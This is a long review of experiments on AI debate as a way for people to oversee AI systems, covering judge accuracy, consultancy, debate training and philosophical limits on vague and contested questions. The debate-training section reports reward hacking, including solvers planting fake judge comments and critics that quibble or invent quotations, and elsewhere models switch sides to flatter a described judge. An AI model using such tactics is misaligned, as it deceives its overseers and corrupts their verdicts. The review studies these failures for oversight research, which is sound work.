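In most of the experiments from 2022 to 2024, debaters argued about a short story that the judge could not read. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not make judges more accurate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that reviews these years, describes two later experiments in which debate did help. Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team and let the debaters show the judge certified quotations from the story. Judges did significantly better with two debaters than with one consultant. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got the same result with AI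 debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Certified quotations served the same purpose as the pixel in the photograph game, because nobody could fake them. Debate helped less when there was no hidden text to quote. Carro and colleagues note that in a 2024 study of such questions, debate did not consistently outperform asking the judge directly.

Two more recent experiments tested whether debate can move human judges towards the truth when the judges start with beliefs of their own, as people do about vaccines and masks but not about a story they haven't read.

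### Judges with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) focuses on COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. This may sound wrong to somebody who believes masks work, so a person's general outlook is a poor guide to such claims. Before getting help, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

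Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy, which defended an assigned answer. The copies could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the false answers. Judges could not open these pages. A session took about eleven minutes, and the researchers kept 448 sessions of each type.

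This is how often the judges were right, in per cent:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Final accuracy was ten points higher after debate than after consultancy, but this advantage came mainly from the mainstream judges, for whom it was 15 points. For the sceptics it was 4.7 points, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The advantage was larger for the mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while debate helped both groups equally.

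Most of the damage came from harmful reversals, in which a judge starts with the right answer and ends with the wrong one. Among mainstream judges, these happened in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Judges who started out right but unsure were especially vulnerable. Of those with initial confidence of 40 or less, 41% lost the right answer in a consultancy, compared with 12% in a debate. Debate's advantage was that it protected right answers, plausibly because a judge who is right always has one debater on their side. It was not significantly better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong.

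In the published results, judges were right 84% of the time when their consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. By these figures, if judges trusted every consultant equally, a single consultant that was right about 70% of the time would have served them as well as a debate did. Many AI systems can probably do better than that on COVID-19. Debate's ten-point advantage is over a consultant that is wrong half the time, so debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the consultant is or somebody suspects that it misleads people on purpose.

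Debate also improved the judges' calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which Jiang and colleagues also used for their consultants. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. Anyone using the consultancy verdicts would have done better to ignore the judges' confidence. Even after a debate, judges who were more than 80% confident were right less often than they expected.

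The experiment probably overstates the benefit of debate, because all 68 judges did the consultancies first and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their first answers in the debates were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies, but careful people with some practice may get more out of any exchange. The 448 debate verdicts also came from only 51 people, so they carry less information than verdicts from 448 different people would. A new experiment that randomly assigned judges to debate or consultancy would settle how much of the ten-point difference is due to the protocol.

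### Judges with weak opinions

For an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues wanted questions on which most people have weak beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, pictures of black holes, and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each pair containing one true statement and one false one.

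The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses after excluding, for example, people who failed an attention check. Each person judged only once, so nobody could learn from earlier debates. Judges first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or haven't developed supersonic aircraft. Roughly half held the correct belief. They then chose between two specific statements, for example about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and said how confident they were. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, in which each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words, and then they chose again. Judges in the consultancy condition questioned one copy instead.

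| What the judges did | Number of judges | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 |

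The 92 people who only read a debate gained 16 points, which is statistically significant even after correcting for the study's many comparisons. Consultancy produced no gain but raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73.

Judges started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers built the pairs so that a false general belief would lead people to the false specific statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is unlikely to believe that the United States banned them. The 45 judges with a false general belief were right only 20% of the time before the debate, which pulled the average down.

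The debates pushed judges towards the truth. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. If the debates had merely confused everybody into guessing, both groups would have switched at the same rate. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence by itself, because fewer than half the judges started out right. Guessing would have raised accuracy to about 50%, and that rise would have been more than half of the reported improvement.

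It is less clear how much the debates helped. These judges got 53 of 92 answers right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The people in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and answered alone before they talked to anyone, so their answers can be added. Of all 324 judges, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched to the wrong one. Luck is a poor explanation for this difference, but the gain is ten points, compared with sixteen for the first 92 judges. Ten is the better estimate because it uses three and a half times as many people and close to half of them were right at the start. About four in ten judges were still wrong after reading the debate.

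The comparison with consultancy is weaker, because only 80 people took part in a consultancy. With all 324 debate judges included, debate produced a gain about 13 points larger than consultancy did, with a margin of error of about 15 points. So the experiment provides good evidence that debate helps people on these questions, but only suggestive evidence that it helps more than consultancy. Rahman and colleagues have stronger evidence on that point, despite the way they selected their judges.

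Dividing the judges further leaves groups too small to support firm conclusions. Among the 92, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% for judges with a false general belief and from 62% to 70% for those with a true one. Neither change is significant by itself, and judges who begin at 20% have far more room to improve, so these results don't establish that debate works best on people who are mistaken. The judges with a false general belief also finished below 50%, so a typical judge in that group still believed the false statement after reading a full refutation of it.

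Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. For example, a judge might read the debate about American policy and then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who learned from the debate that such aircraft carried passengers should find the second question easier. Judges got 58.4% of these related questions right, close to the 57.6% for the debated question, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the result wasn't significantly better than chance, and the range of plausible values runs from 49% to 67%. These judges also answered different questions before and after the debate, so the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% could partly reflect easier questions. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the benefit transfers, which matters a great deal for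 oversight because nobody can hold a debate about every question.

### Votes, discussions and confidence

The highest accuracy came from combining several people's answers. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three judges who had read the same debate and took a vote in each group, giving more weight to more confident judges. The groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

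The researchers formed the groups afterwards from judges in the other experiments, so the result isn't separate evidence that debate works. The weighting added little, since a simple majority vote got 62.5%, a difference of two groups out of 72. That is almost exactly the 62.8% expected if three people judge independently and each is right 58.6% of the time. The finding is still useful in practice, because an overseer with three judges gains about four percentage points over a single judge by asking them separately and counting votes.

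Letting the judges talk to each other made them more confident but not more accurate, which was also the effect of a consultant. In the human discussion groups, a neutral coordinator kept a chat going for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Judges' confidence was still informative right after a debate. Accuracy rose to 75% when the researchers kept only the 28% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest back for more work, though the remaining questions would presumably be the hard ones.

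### AI judges

Training a model by debate takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers use weaker AI models as judges. The two experiments gave different results on how well this works. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people. The figure rose to 78.5% when the researchers told the AI judges to adopt the background and beliefs of particular human participants and shared those details with the debaters.

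Carro and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently benefit AI judges. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They argue that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The AI judges had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from debate and could be persuaded to abandon many correct answers.

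The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs, to mimic the human participants. Among judges given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to abandon it if the debate gave good enough reasons. A judge that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.

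A more basic problem was that the smaller judges' verdicts depended heavily on which argument they read first. Without any planted belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 68% of the time when the correct side came first and 27% of the time when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% and 42% of the time. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither could answer the other within a round. Always putting the correct side first would have greatly overstated these judges' accuracy.

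Increasing the number of AI judges on a panel from three to seven also made no significant difference to final accuracy under any of the protocols. When copies of one model discussed their verdicts, judges tended to give in to the majority, and those who held the correct belief gave in more readily. In panels of seven copies, outvoted judges with the true belief abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with the false belief switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, outvoted judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personal backgrounds written into their instructions, so the researchers can't say whether the mix of models or the backgrounds made them better.

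### Debaters trained to win

In all of these experiments with human judges, the AI debaters were ordinary models following instructions. But debate is meant to be a training method, and a model trained on thousands of verdicts may find ways to win that a model without that training would not try.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate copies of itself. The training made judges significantly more accurate, which an earlier attempt at training debaters had failed to do. The judge could not read the stories being debated but could still rely on quotations from them.

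In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which had no hidden text, a critic largely stopped the model from fooling a weak judge. Without the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed there. Training with the answer key raised it to 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between the peak without it and the answer-key result. The researchers care more that accuracy held steady, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

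Without a critic, the model learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. The behavior disappeared once a critic argued against the model.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the critic's reward was its share of the votes. By the end of training, the critic rarely conceded anything, because objecting earned it more reward. Some of its objections were good ones about skipped steps. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The critic learned to quibble even though mathematics problems are unusually precise and leave little room for it.

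When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Allowing the solver to reply restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing it close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for giving the correct verdict on each solution, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to give the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The model could identify correct solutions but had trouble convincing a stubborn, inconsistent judge.

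Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions also became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy, because the model could already solve most of them and its makers had to limit how long it could reason. Together, the experiments suggest that debate training can improve a model's answers even while making its critiques less honest. That may be tolerable if developers use only the answers, but it is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to read the debates. These training experiments used only AI judges, so they don't show how a trained debater would affect a human judge.

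Research on persuasion offers some evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than both elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, according to Clark's *Import AI 462* (2026). The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI moved them by 5.9 points more than that.

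In those conversations nobody argued for the other side, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They strengthen the case against relying on a single adviser, since the same persuasive skill would work just as well for a falsehood. They don't show whether a second debater of equal skill would cancel it out. Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made judges more accurate, but those judges had certified quotations. Rahman and colleagues used only GPT-4o as a debater with human judges, and Carro and colleagues used only Claude Opus 4.5, so neither experiment can show whether people gain more or less from debate as the debaters become more persuasive.

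### What the experimenters took out

Both teams wanted false answers that sounded plausible, much as Hermogenes wanted each side of a case to have persuasive arguments. They also removed questions that might not have a right answer.

Before reviewing the COVID-19 claims by hand, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen them. They told it to exclude vague claims, broad terms that nobody could clearly verify, and facts that might have changed since 2020. Under these rules, an experimenter could ask whether Alice's payment code ever charges a customer twice, but not whether money refunded the next day counts as "lost".

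A few vague words remained in the claims, such as "minor" in "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread." Two people could agree on exactly what share of infections comes from people without symptoms and still disagree about whether that share is minor, and the experiment would have scored one of them as wrong.

Carro and colleagues accepted only topics that they could verify objectively. They left divisive political questions and other subjects people feel most strongly about for a separate study, pointing out that these often have no ground truth. Some vagueness remained in the topics they used. For example, one general statement is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, and its truth depends on what printed tissue must be able to do to count as an organ. The authors wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

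Their rule required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning, so that the two couldn't defend the same position in different words. This also meant that a debater could never assume the general belief behind its opponent's statement. The debate on American aviation policy shows how much this can matter. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then changed its priorities after concluding that such flights weren't viable.

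These two statements don't flatly contradict each other. The American government did fund a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the money in 1971. A debater free to choose its own arguments could have defended the "false" statement with this history, and a judge who accepted it would have been partly right. The rule prevented that defence by requiring the dishonest debater to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic airliner. The debater argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist, which its opponent could rebut just by mentioning Concorde.

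The rule therefore made the debates easier to score, and probably easier to judge, by giving the two sides something definite to disagree about, as the ancient teachers would have advised. In training, a dishonest debater would have no reason to commit to the most easily refuted version of its case. It could retreat to whichever reading of its claim was true, as the dishonest side did in the iceberg debates.

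## What can a debate track when there is no agreed answer?

Experimenters usually leave out questions that might have no right answer, but people who use AI systems still ask them. Whether the winner of a debate over such a question can be right depends on the question. If the difficulty comes from a vague word, it also depends on what vagueness is.

### Is a man of 180 centimetres tall?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Sorensen distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to a method from absolute borderline cases, which no possible inquiry could settle. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, but this is borderline only relative to that method, because she can calculate his body mass index and consult a more detailed chart if she is still in doubt. One of Sorensen's absolute borderline cases is whether a man of 1.8 metres is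 tall. Comparing him only with Dutchmen doesn't remove the problem, because some men are borderline tall for Dutchmen.

The ancient sorites paradox shows why such cases are hard to explain. A man of 210 centimetres is tall. If one man is tall, surely a man one millimetre shorter is tall too. Repeating that step 600 times leads to the conclusion that a man of 150 centimetres is tall. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and their answers have different consequences for a judge who must choose between "He is tall" and "He isn't tall".

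Epistemicists think that "tall" has an exact boundary, perhaps at 179.3 centimetres, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of this view, holds that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word. Nobody can survey all those dispositions, and nobody knows how they add up to a boundary. The view's main attraction is that it preserves ordinary logic. Every statement is true or false, and the sorites argument fails because one of its 600 steps is false. But even supporters grant that the view is intuitively implausible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) notes. If there were an exact threshold for being old, it would make sense for a man to fear he had just passed it, but Hartry Field denies that a rational man can have this fear.

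If epistemicism is true, one of the two debaters is right about the man of 180 centimetres, so a forced verdict can be correct, but only by luck. Williamson argues that a judge can know that a man is tall only if a slightly shorter man would also be tall, and this condition fails close to the boundary. The debaters don't know where the boundary is either. Training would reward one of them, and nobody could find out whether that debater's answer was correct.

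Supervaluationists, including Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, think there is no hidden boundary because speakers have never settled on one. Suppose that ordinary usage allows any cut-off from 175 to 185 centimetres. A man of 190 centimetres is tall on every permitted cut-off, so "He is tall" is true of him. For a man of 170 centimetres it is false. For a man of 180 centimetres it is true on some permitted cut-offs and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "Either he is tall or he isn't" is still true, because it is true on every cut-off. The drawback is that "There is a height at which men stop being tall" is also true, although it isn't true of any particular height. The range of permitted cut-offs is also vague.

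On this view, neither debater's answer is true and every forced verdict is a mistake. Supervaluationists accept that the man must be either tall or not tall, but they deny that one debater must therefore be right.

A third view is that there is nothing to discover, so the parties have to decide. Varzi (2003) points out that our concept of baldness and our linguistic practices don't specify an exact number of hairs. Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro hold that one competent speaker can call a borderline man tall, another can deny it, and neither is mistaken. On this view, a forced verdict would be a decision about how to use the word.

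Sorensen objects that borderline cases don't behave like matters of choice. A professor who writes "judgment" loses no confidence on learning that "judgement" is also allowed. But people who call somebody tall usually back off when they learn that he is a borderline case, as if they had lost their grounds for saying it. Sorensen also argues that stipulating a cut-off changes the topic to a different one that sounds the same.

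People often need to change the topic, though. A tailor who has to decide which customers get longer trousers could ask debaters to argue for a cut-off of 178 or 183 centimetres. Sorensen suggests judging sharper definitions by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much existing usage they preserve, and debaters can compare the cut-offs on all three. Once the tailor has picked one, measuring a customer's height is enough to decide whether they get longer trousers.

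Barnes and Christiano gave a similar job to a "question-definer", who answered debaters' questions about the wording of a physics puzzle without seeing the debate or the solution. The definer could look for the intended meaning by reading other puzzles from the same set, which showed what simplifications their author usually made. But the definer would have to invent a cut-off for "tall", and that choice would decide the debate.

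Designers can leave the philosophical dispute open. If the man is an absolute borderline case, then on any of these views a debater who says so tells the judge something more useful than "yes" or "no". Such debates therefore need a verdict of "borderline", separate from "not proven".

### Concepts that people keep contesting

An agreed cut-off would end the argument about the man's height. It is much harder to imagine one that would settle whether a country that bars prisoners from voting is a democracy. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie called "democracy" an essentially contested concept in his 1956 paper *Essentially Contested Concepts*, and thought the same of "art" and "social justice".

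Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept. People must use the word to praise some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as the achievement. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the word. People who are confused and talking about two different things could still meet these five conditions, so Gallie added two more. All sides must trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help preserve or develop what was good in that example.

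Gallie imagines a sport in which spectators judge teams by style instead of by score. Each team has its own style and its own supporters, who keep trying to persuade everyone else that their team is the true champion. Gallie thought that arguments couldn't end such a dispute but that respectable arguments and evidence could sustain it. A good argument might rightly win over one supporter even if not everyone ought to be convinced by it.

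Critics have objected to the condition about a shared example because it is hard to say what the example is. For democracy, Gallie could offer only a long tradition of demands and revolts against inequality. Christine Swanton separately argued in 1985 that one interpretation could be best even if the dispute never ends. People may disagree about democracy for centuries even though some understand it better than others.

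If Gallie is right, two judges could read the same good debate about democracy, reach opposite conclusions and both improve their understanding. Training can't count both as successes because it rewards one answer at a time, so over many debates the model would learn whichever use of "democracy" is most popular among its judges. It would pass that use on to everyone who asks, which could weaken the competition between uses that Gallie thought valuable. If Swanton is right, there may be a best interpretation for debate to find, but developers would need some way other than the verdict to recognise it.

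### When the parties share too little to argue

The supporters in Gallie's sport agree on what game they are watching. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), Robert Fogelin considered people who don't share even that much. He said ordinary arguments work because the parties share many beliefs and ways of settling disputes. He called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash of underlying principles. Even when the parties in such a disagreement are calm, consistent and well informed, answering every objection may bring them no closer to agreement.

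Fogelin's examples were abortion and quotas that favour disadvantaged groups. In a debate about abortion, finding the exact issue, as the ancient teachers advised, stops the two sides from arguing past each other. They may then discover that they disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person, and that neither has a premise the other accepts. Fogelin concluded that argument is impossible to the extent that the two sides lack a shared background, which leaves only persuasion. Medieval logicians had a similar maxim, that there is no disputing with someone who denies the principles.

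A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post raised a similar problem for AI debate. An atheist says that God can't explain the complexity of life, because God would be even more complex. A Christian replies that God is perfectly simple. The commenter argued that each side's beliefs support one another, so comparing the two arguments step by step makes no progress.

Andrew Lugg replied to Fogelin in 1986 that people can start a discussion without common ground, because the discussion may produce it. Richard Feldman (2005) argued that two people who can't support their principles may both have good reason to suspend judgement, and that this is a rational way to resolve a disagreement. Karl Popper had already attacked the idea that principles are beyond discussion, which he called the "myth of the framework". For example, someone who says that only beings able to reason have a right to life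 has to say whether newborn babies have one. Questions like this can show that a set of principles is inconsistent or that its defender won't accept its consequences. They can't settle a disagreement between two people who each accept all the consequences of their own principles.

Lugg's and Feldman's replies assume that the parties are free to change their minds or withhold judgement, but a debater with an assigned answer is not. Unlike the parties in Fogelin's examples, two copies of one model presumably share nearly all their starting points and disagree only because somebody told them to. The judges are the ones who lack common ground. Suppose Alice defends a quota on the ground that groups can have claims of justice, and Bob says that only individuals can. A judge who already agrees with one of these principles will pick the debater who defends it. Better debaters might make judges on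 both sides more confident in their choices.

### Judging which answer is better

Barnes and Christiano's rule is that judges should pick the better answer instead of the true one. They meant it for sentences such as "The King of France is bald". Bertrand Russell thought this sentence was false, because it implies that France has a king. P. F. Strawson thought it was neither true nor false, because the question of whether the king is bald doesn't arise. A judge who only has to pick the better answer doesn't need to decide which of them was right. If the question is "Is the King of France bald?", then "France has no king" is a better answer than either "yes" or "no".

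This also works for vague words, as long as the debaters can write their own answers. "He is taller than the average American man but shorter than the average young Dutchman" is true, and a better answer than "He is tall" or "He isn't tall". Barnes and Christiano let debaters propose alternative answers to each other's subquestions, so a debater could offer this one. If the answers are assigned, the judge has to decide which of two poor answers is better.

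It is also unclear what makes an answer "better". Barnes and Christiano wanted a more practical notion of "truthfulness/helpfulness/usefulness", but these qualities can favour different answers. "Yes" would help a tailor deciding whether to stock longer trousers for our man, and "no" would help a basketball coach looking for a centre. If the question includes who is asking and why, the debaters can argue about which answer serves that purpose, which is largely a matter of fact. Otherwise the judge has to imagine a purpose. On a moral question, the judge must also decide what matters most, so asking for the better answer makes the outcome depend on the judge's values without settling the dispute.

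Even a narrow definition of "better" may not keep those values out. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 27,756 persuasive arguments covering subjective, harmful and misinformed claims. They told the judges to rate only the rhetoric, but the judges still scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs above a well-made argument against it. In 88% of the failures the researchers analysed, the judge had inflated the rating because it agreed with the claim.

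Allowing the judge to declare a tie is of limited help, because the judge may still pick a side on a contested question. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which people disagree, ranging from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. They tested five AI models, which could always give a neutral answer. Asked a controversial question directly, a model often answered that the matter was debatable. Neutral verdicts were between 35 and 75 percentage points less common, depending on the model, when copies of the model debated the question and another copy judged.

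How often a debate ended in a tie depended mostly on the judge. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever of the five models played the debaters. If ties had reflected how evenly matched the arguments were, changing the debaters should have made more difference.

A tie isn't always the right verdict on these questions. The collection includes "Are there parallel universes?", which presumably has an answer that nobody knows. Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about which questions belong in it, and that a model's makers may sometimes want it to take a side. But two judges with such different tie rates can't both be right about how often the arguments are balanced.

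### Debates on 145 subjective questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran a full set of debates on questions without an answer key. They started with 250 moral scenarios and 50 contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then paraphrased the questions and dropped any on which at least one model was inconsistent. This left 145 of the 300, so rewording made at least one model inconsistent on more than half of the questions.

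The remaining questions are those on which the models had firm opinions, and some are hardly contested. In one scenario, a judge could take a large bribe to let off a clearly guilty defendant, and in another, a student could search the internet for answers during an exam. Few people would defend the bribe or the cheating, so the results may not carry over to questions that divide people.

In each debate, the two sides made three speeches of up to about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged them all.

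Some debaters could choose their side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's prior belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. All four models frequently switched to the side the judge would favor, but they rarely switched without a description. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often as consultants, and the two OpenAI models more often as debaters.

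The models were told to convince the judge, so switching was a reasonable way to do that. But switching suggests a problem for the original version of debate, in which debaters choose their own answers. A debater that knows the judge's opinions may open with them. The experiment doesn't show whether this wins, because the vindictive judge didn't exist. The researchers told the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective and gave it no personality.

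They also compared two speaking orders. In simultaneous debates, neither side saw the other's speech until the round ended. In sequential debates, the second speaker could answer the first within the same round and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so a judge with no preference would have picked the second speaker about 145 times. Luck alone would give the second speaker more than 162 wins only about one time in fifty. In five of the six pairs, all except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won far more often than luck would explain.

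Some of that advantage may have come from the sides the speakers defended rather than the order in which they spoke. The first speaker always chose a side, often to please the imaginary judge, and the second speaker had to take the other. A model that chose to defend vigilante justice for this reason probably left its opponent with the easier case to make to the real judge. An experiment that assigned sides at random and varied only the order would separate the two explanations.

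Carro and colleagues compared the models' persuasiveness using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

| Debater | Simultaneous debates | Sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

They then calculated separate ratings for debates in which a model argued for its prior belief and those in which it argued against it. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for it, and so were the consultants. Carro and colleagues regard this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In their view, a lie requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false, so researchers can study lying even where nobody knows the truth.

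Another possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with the winning side. When Carro and colleagues repeated a question with different debaters, the judge tended to pick the same side: 84.5% of the time in simultaneous debates, 85.9% in sequential debates and 77.7% in consultancies. Random verdicts would give 58% to 64%, because one side usually comes out ahead by chance. The researchers suggest that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role. The debaters and the judge are all commercial chatbots that probably share many moral opinions. If so, a debater that argues for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's too, and might win for that reason even if sincerity made no difference. Asking the judge for its opinion before each debate would help to show which explanation is right.

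The ratings of individual arguments also make the sincerity explanation look weaker. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's prior belief and one against it. It preferred the arguments against the prior belief for their relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). So models won more often when they argued for what they believed, even though GPT-5-chat rated their arguments for the other side more highly. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort in people and leads to more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. Different models judged the debates and the individual arguments, so differences between the judges may explain some of the conflict. Either way, a designer who tells the judge to pick the "better" answer may get a different winner depending on whether "better" means better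 argued or correct.

No human judged any of these debates, and the researchers couldn't measure accuracy without an answer key. The results show only what persuades Claude 3.5 Haiku and what GPT-5-chat rates highly.

### Testing verdicts without an answer key

Researchers can still check whether a verdict stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the speeches, rewording the question or bringing in another judge. If swapping the speeches changes the verdict, their order helped to decide it, and the researchers have found a fault without needing to know the right answer.

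A verdict that passes these tests may still be wrong. A judge who ignores the debate and always votes for a prior opinion will give perfectly stable verdicts. Two judges with different cut-offs for "tall" will each be stable too, but they will always disagree about a man whose height lies between the two cut-offs. Researchers would notice this disagreement only if they recruited both judges.

Experiments on questions with known answers show that agreement can grow while accuracy falls. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges with planted beliefs discuss a debate until they agreed. The majority was right in 49.0% of panels before the discussion, and the agreed answer was right in 44.0% afterwards. An observer without the answer key would have seen only that the panels agreed.

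When a word is vague, disagreement among judges may be a good sign, since people do disagree about borderline cases. The *Vagueness* article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with a curve for "tall", whose cut-off averages 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. On that curve, "tall" has a 50% chance of applying to a man of 180 centimetres and about an 84% chance of applying to a man of 185.

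Vague words have clear cases as well as borderline ones, which suggests a way to test debates about them. Researchers could hold debates about whether a man is tall, for every height from 150 to 210 centimetres. There is a right answer at both ends of the range, so they could measure accuracy for those heights. In the middle there may not be one, but a judge who calls a man of 180 centimetres tall can't consistently deny that a man of 183 is tall. If the share of "tall" verdicts rises smoothly with height, the verdicts at least depend on height. If it jumps up and down, something else is deciding them, such as which debater was more skilful.

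Value questions have fewer clear cases for such a test, but judges' preferences can still be checked for consistency. If a judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska, those verdicts can't all reflect one ranking, and a developer shouldn't train a model on them as if they did. But a judge who always preferred the most expensive destination would pass this check while ignoring what the couple wanted from their holiday.
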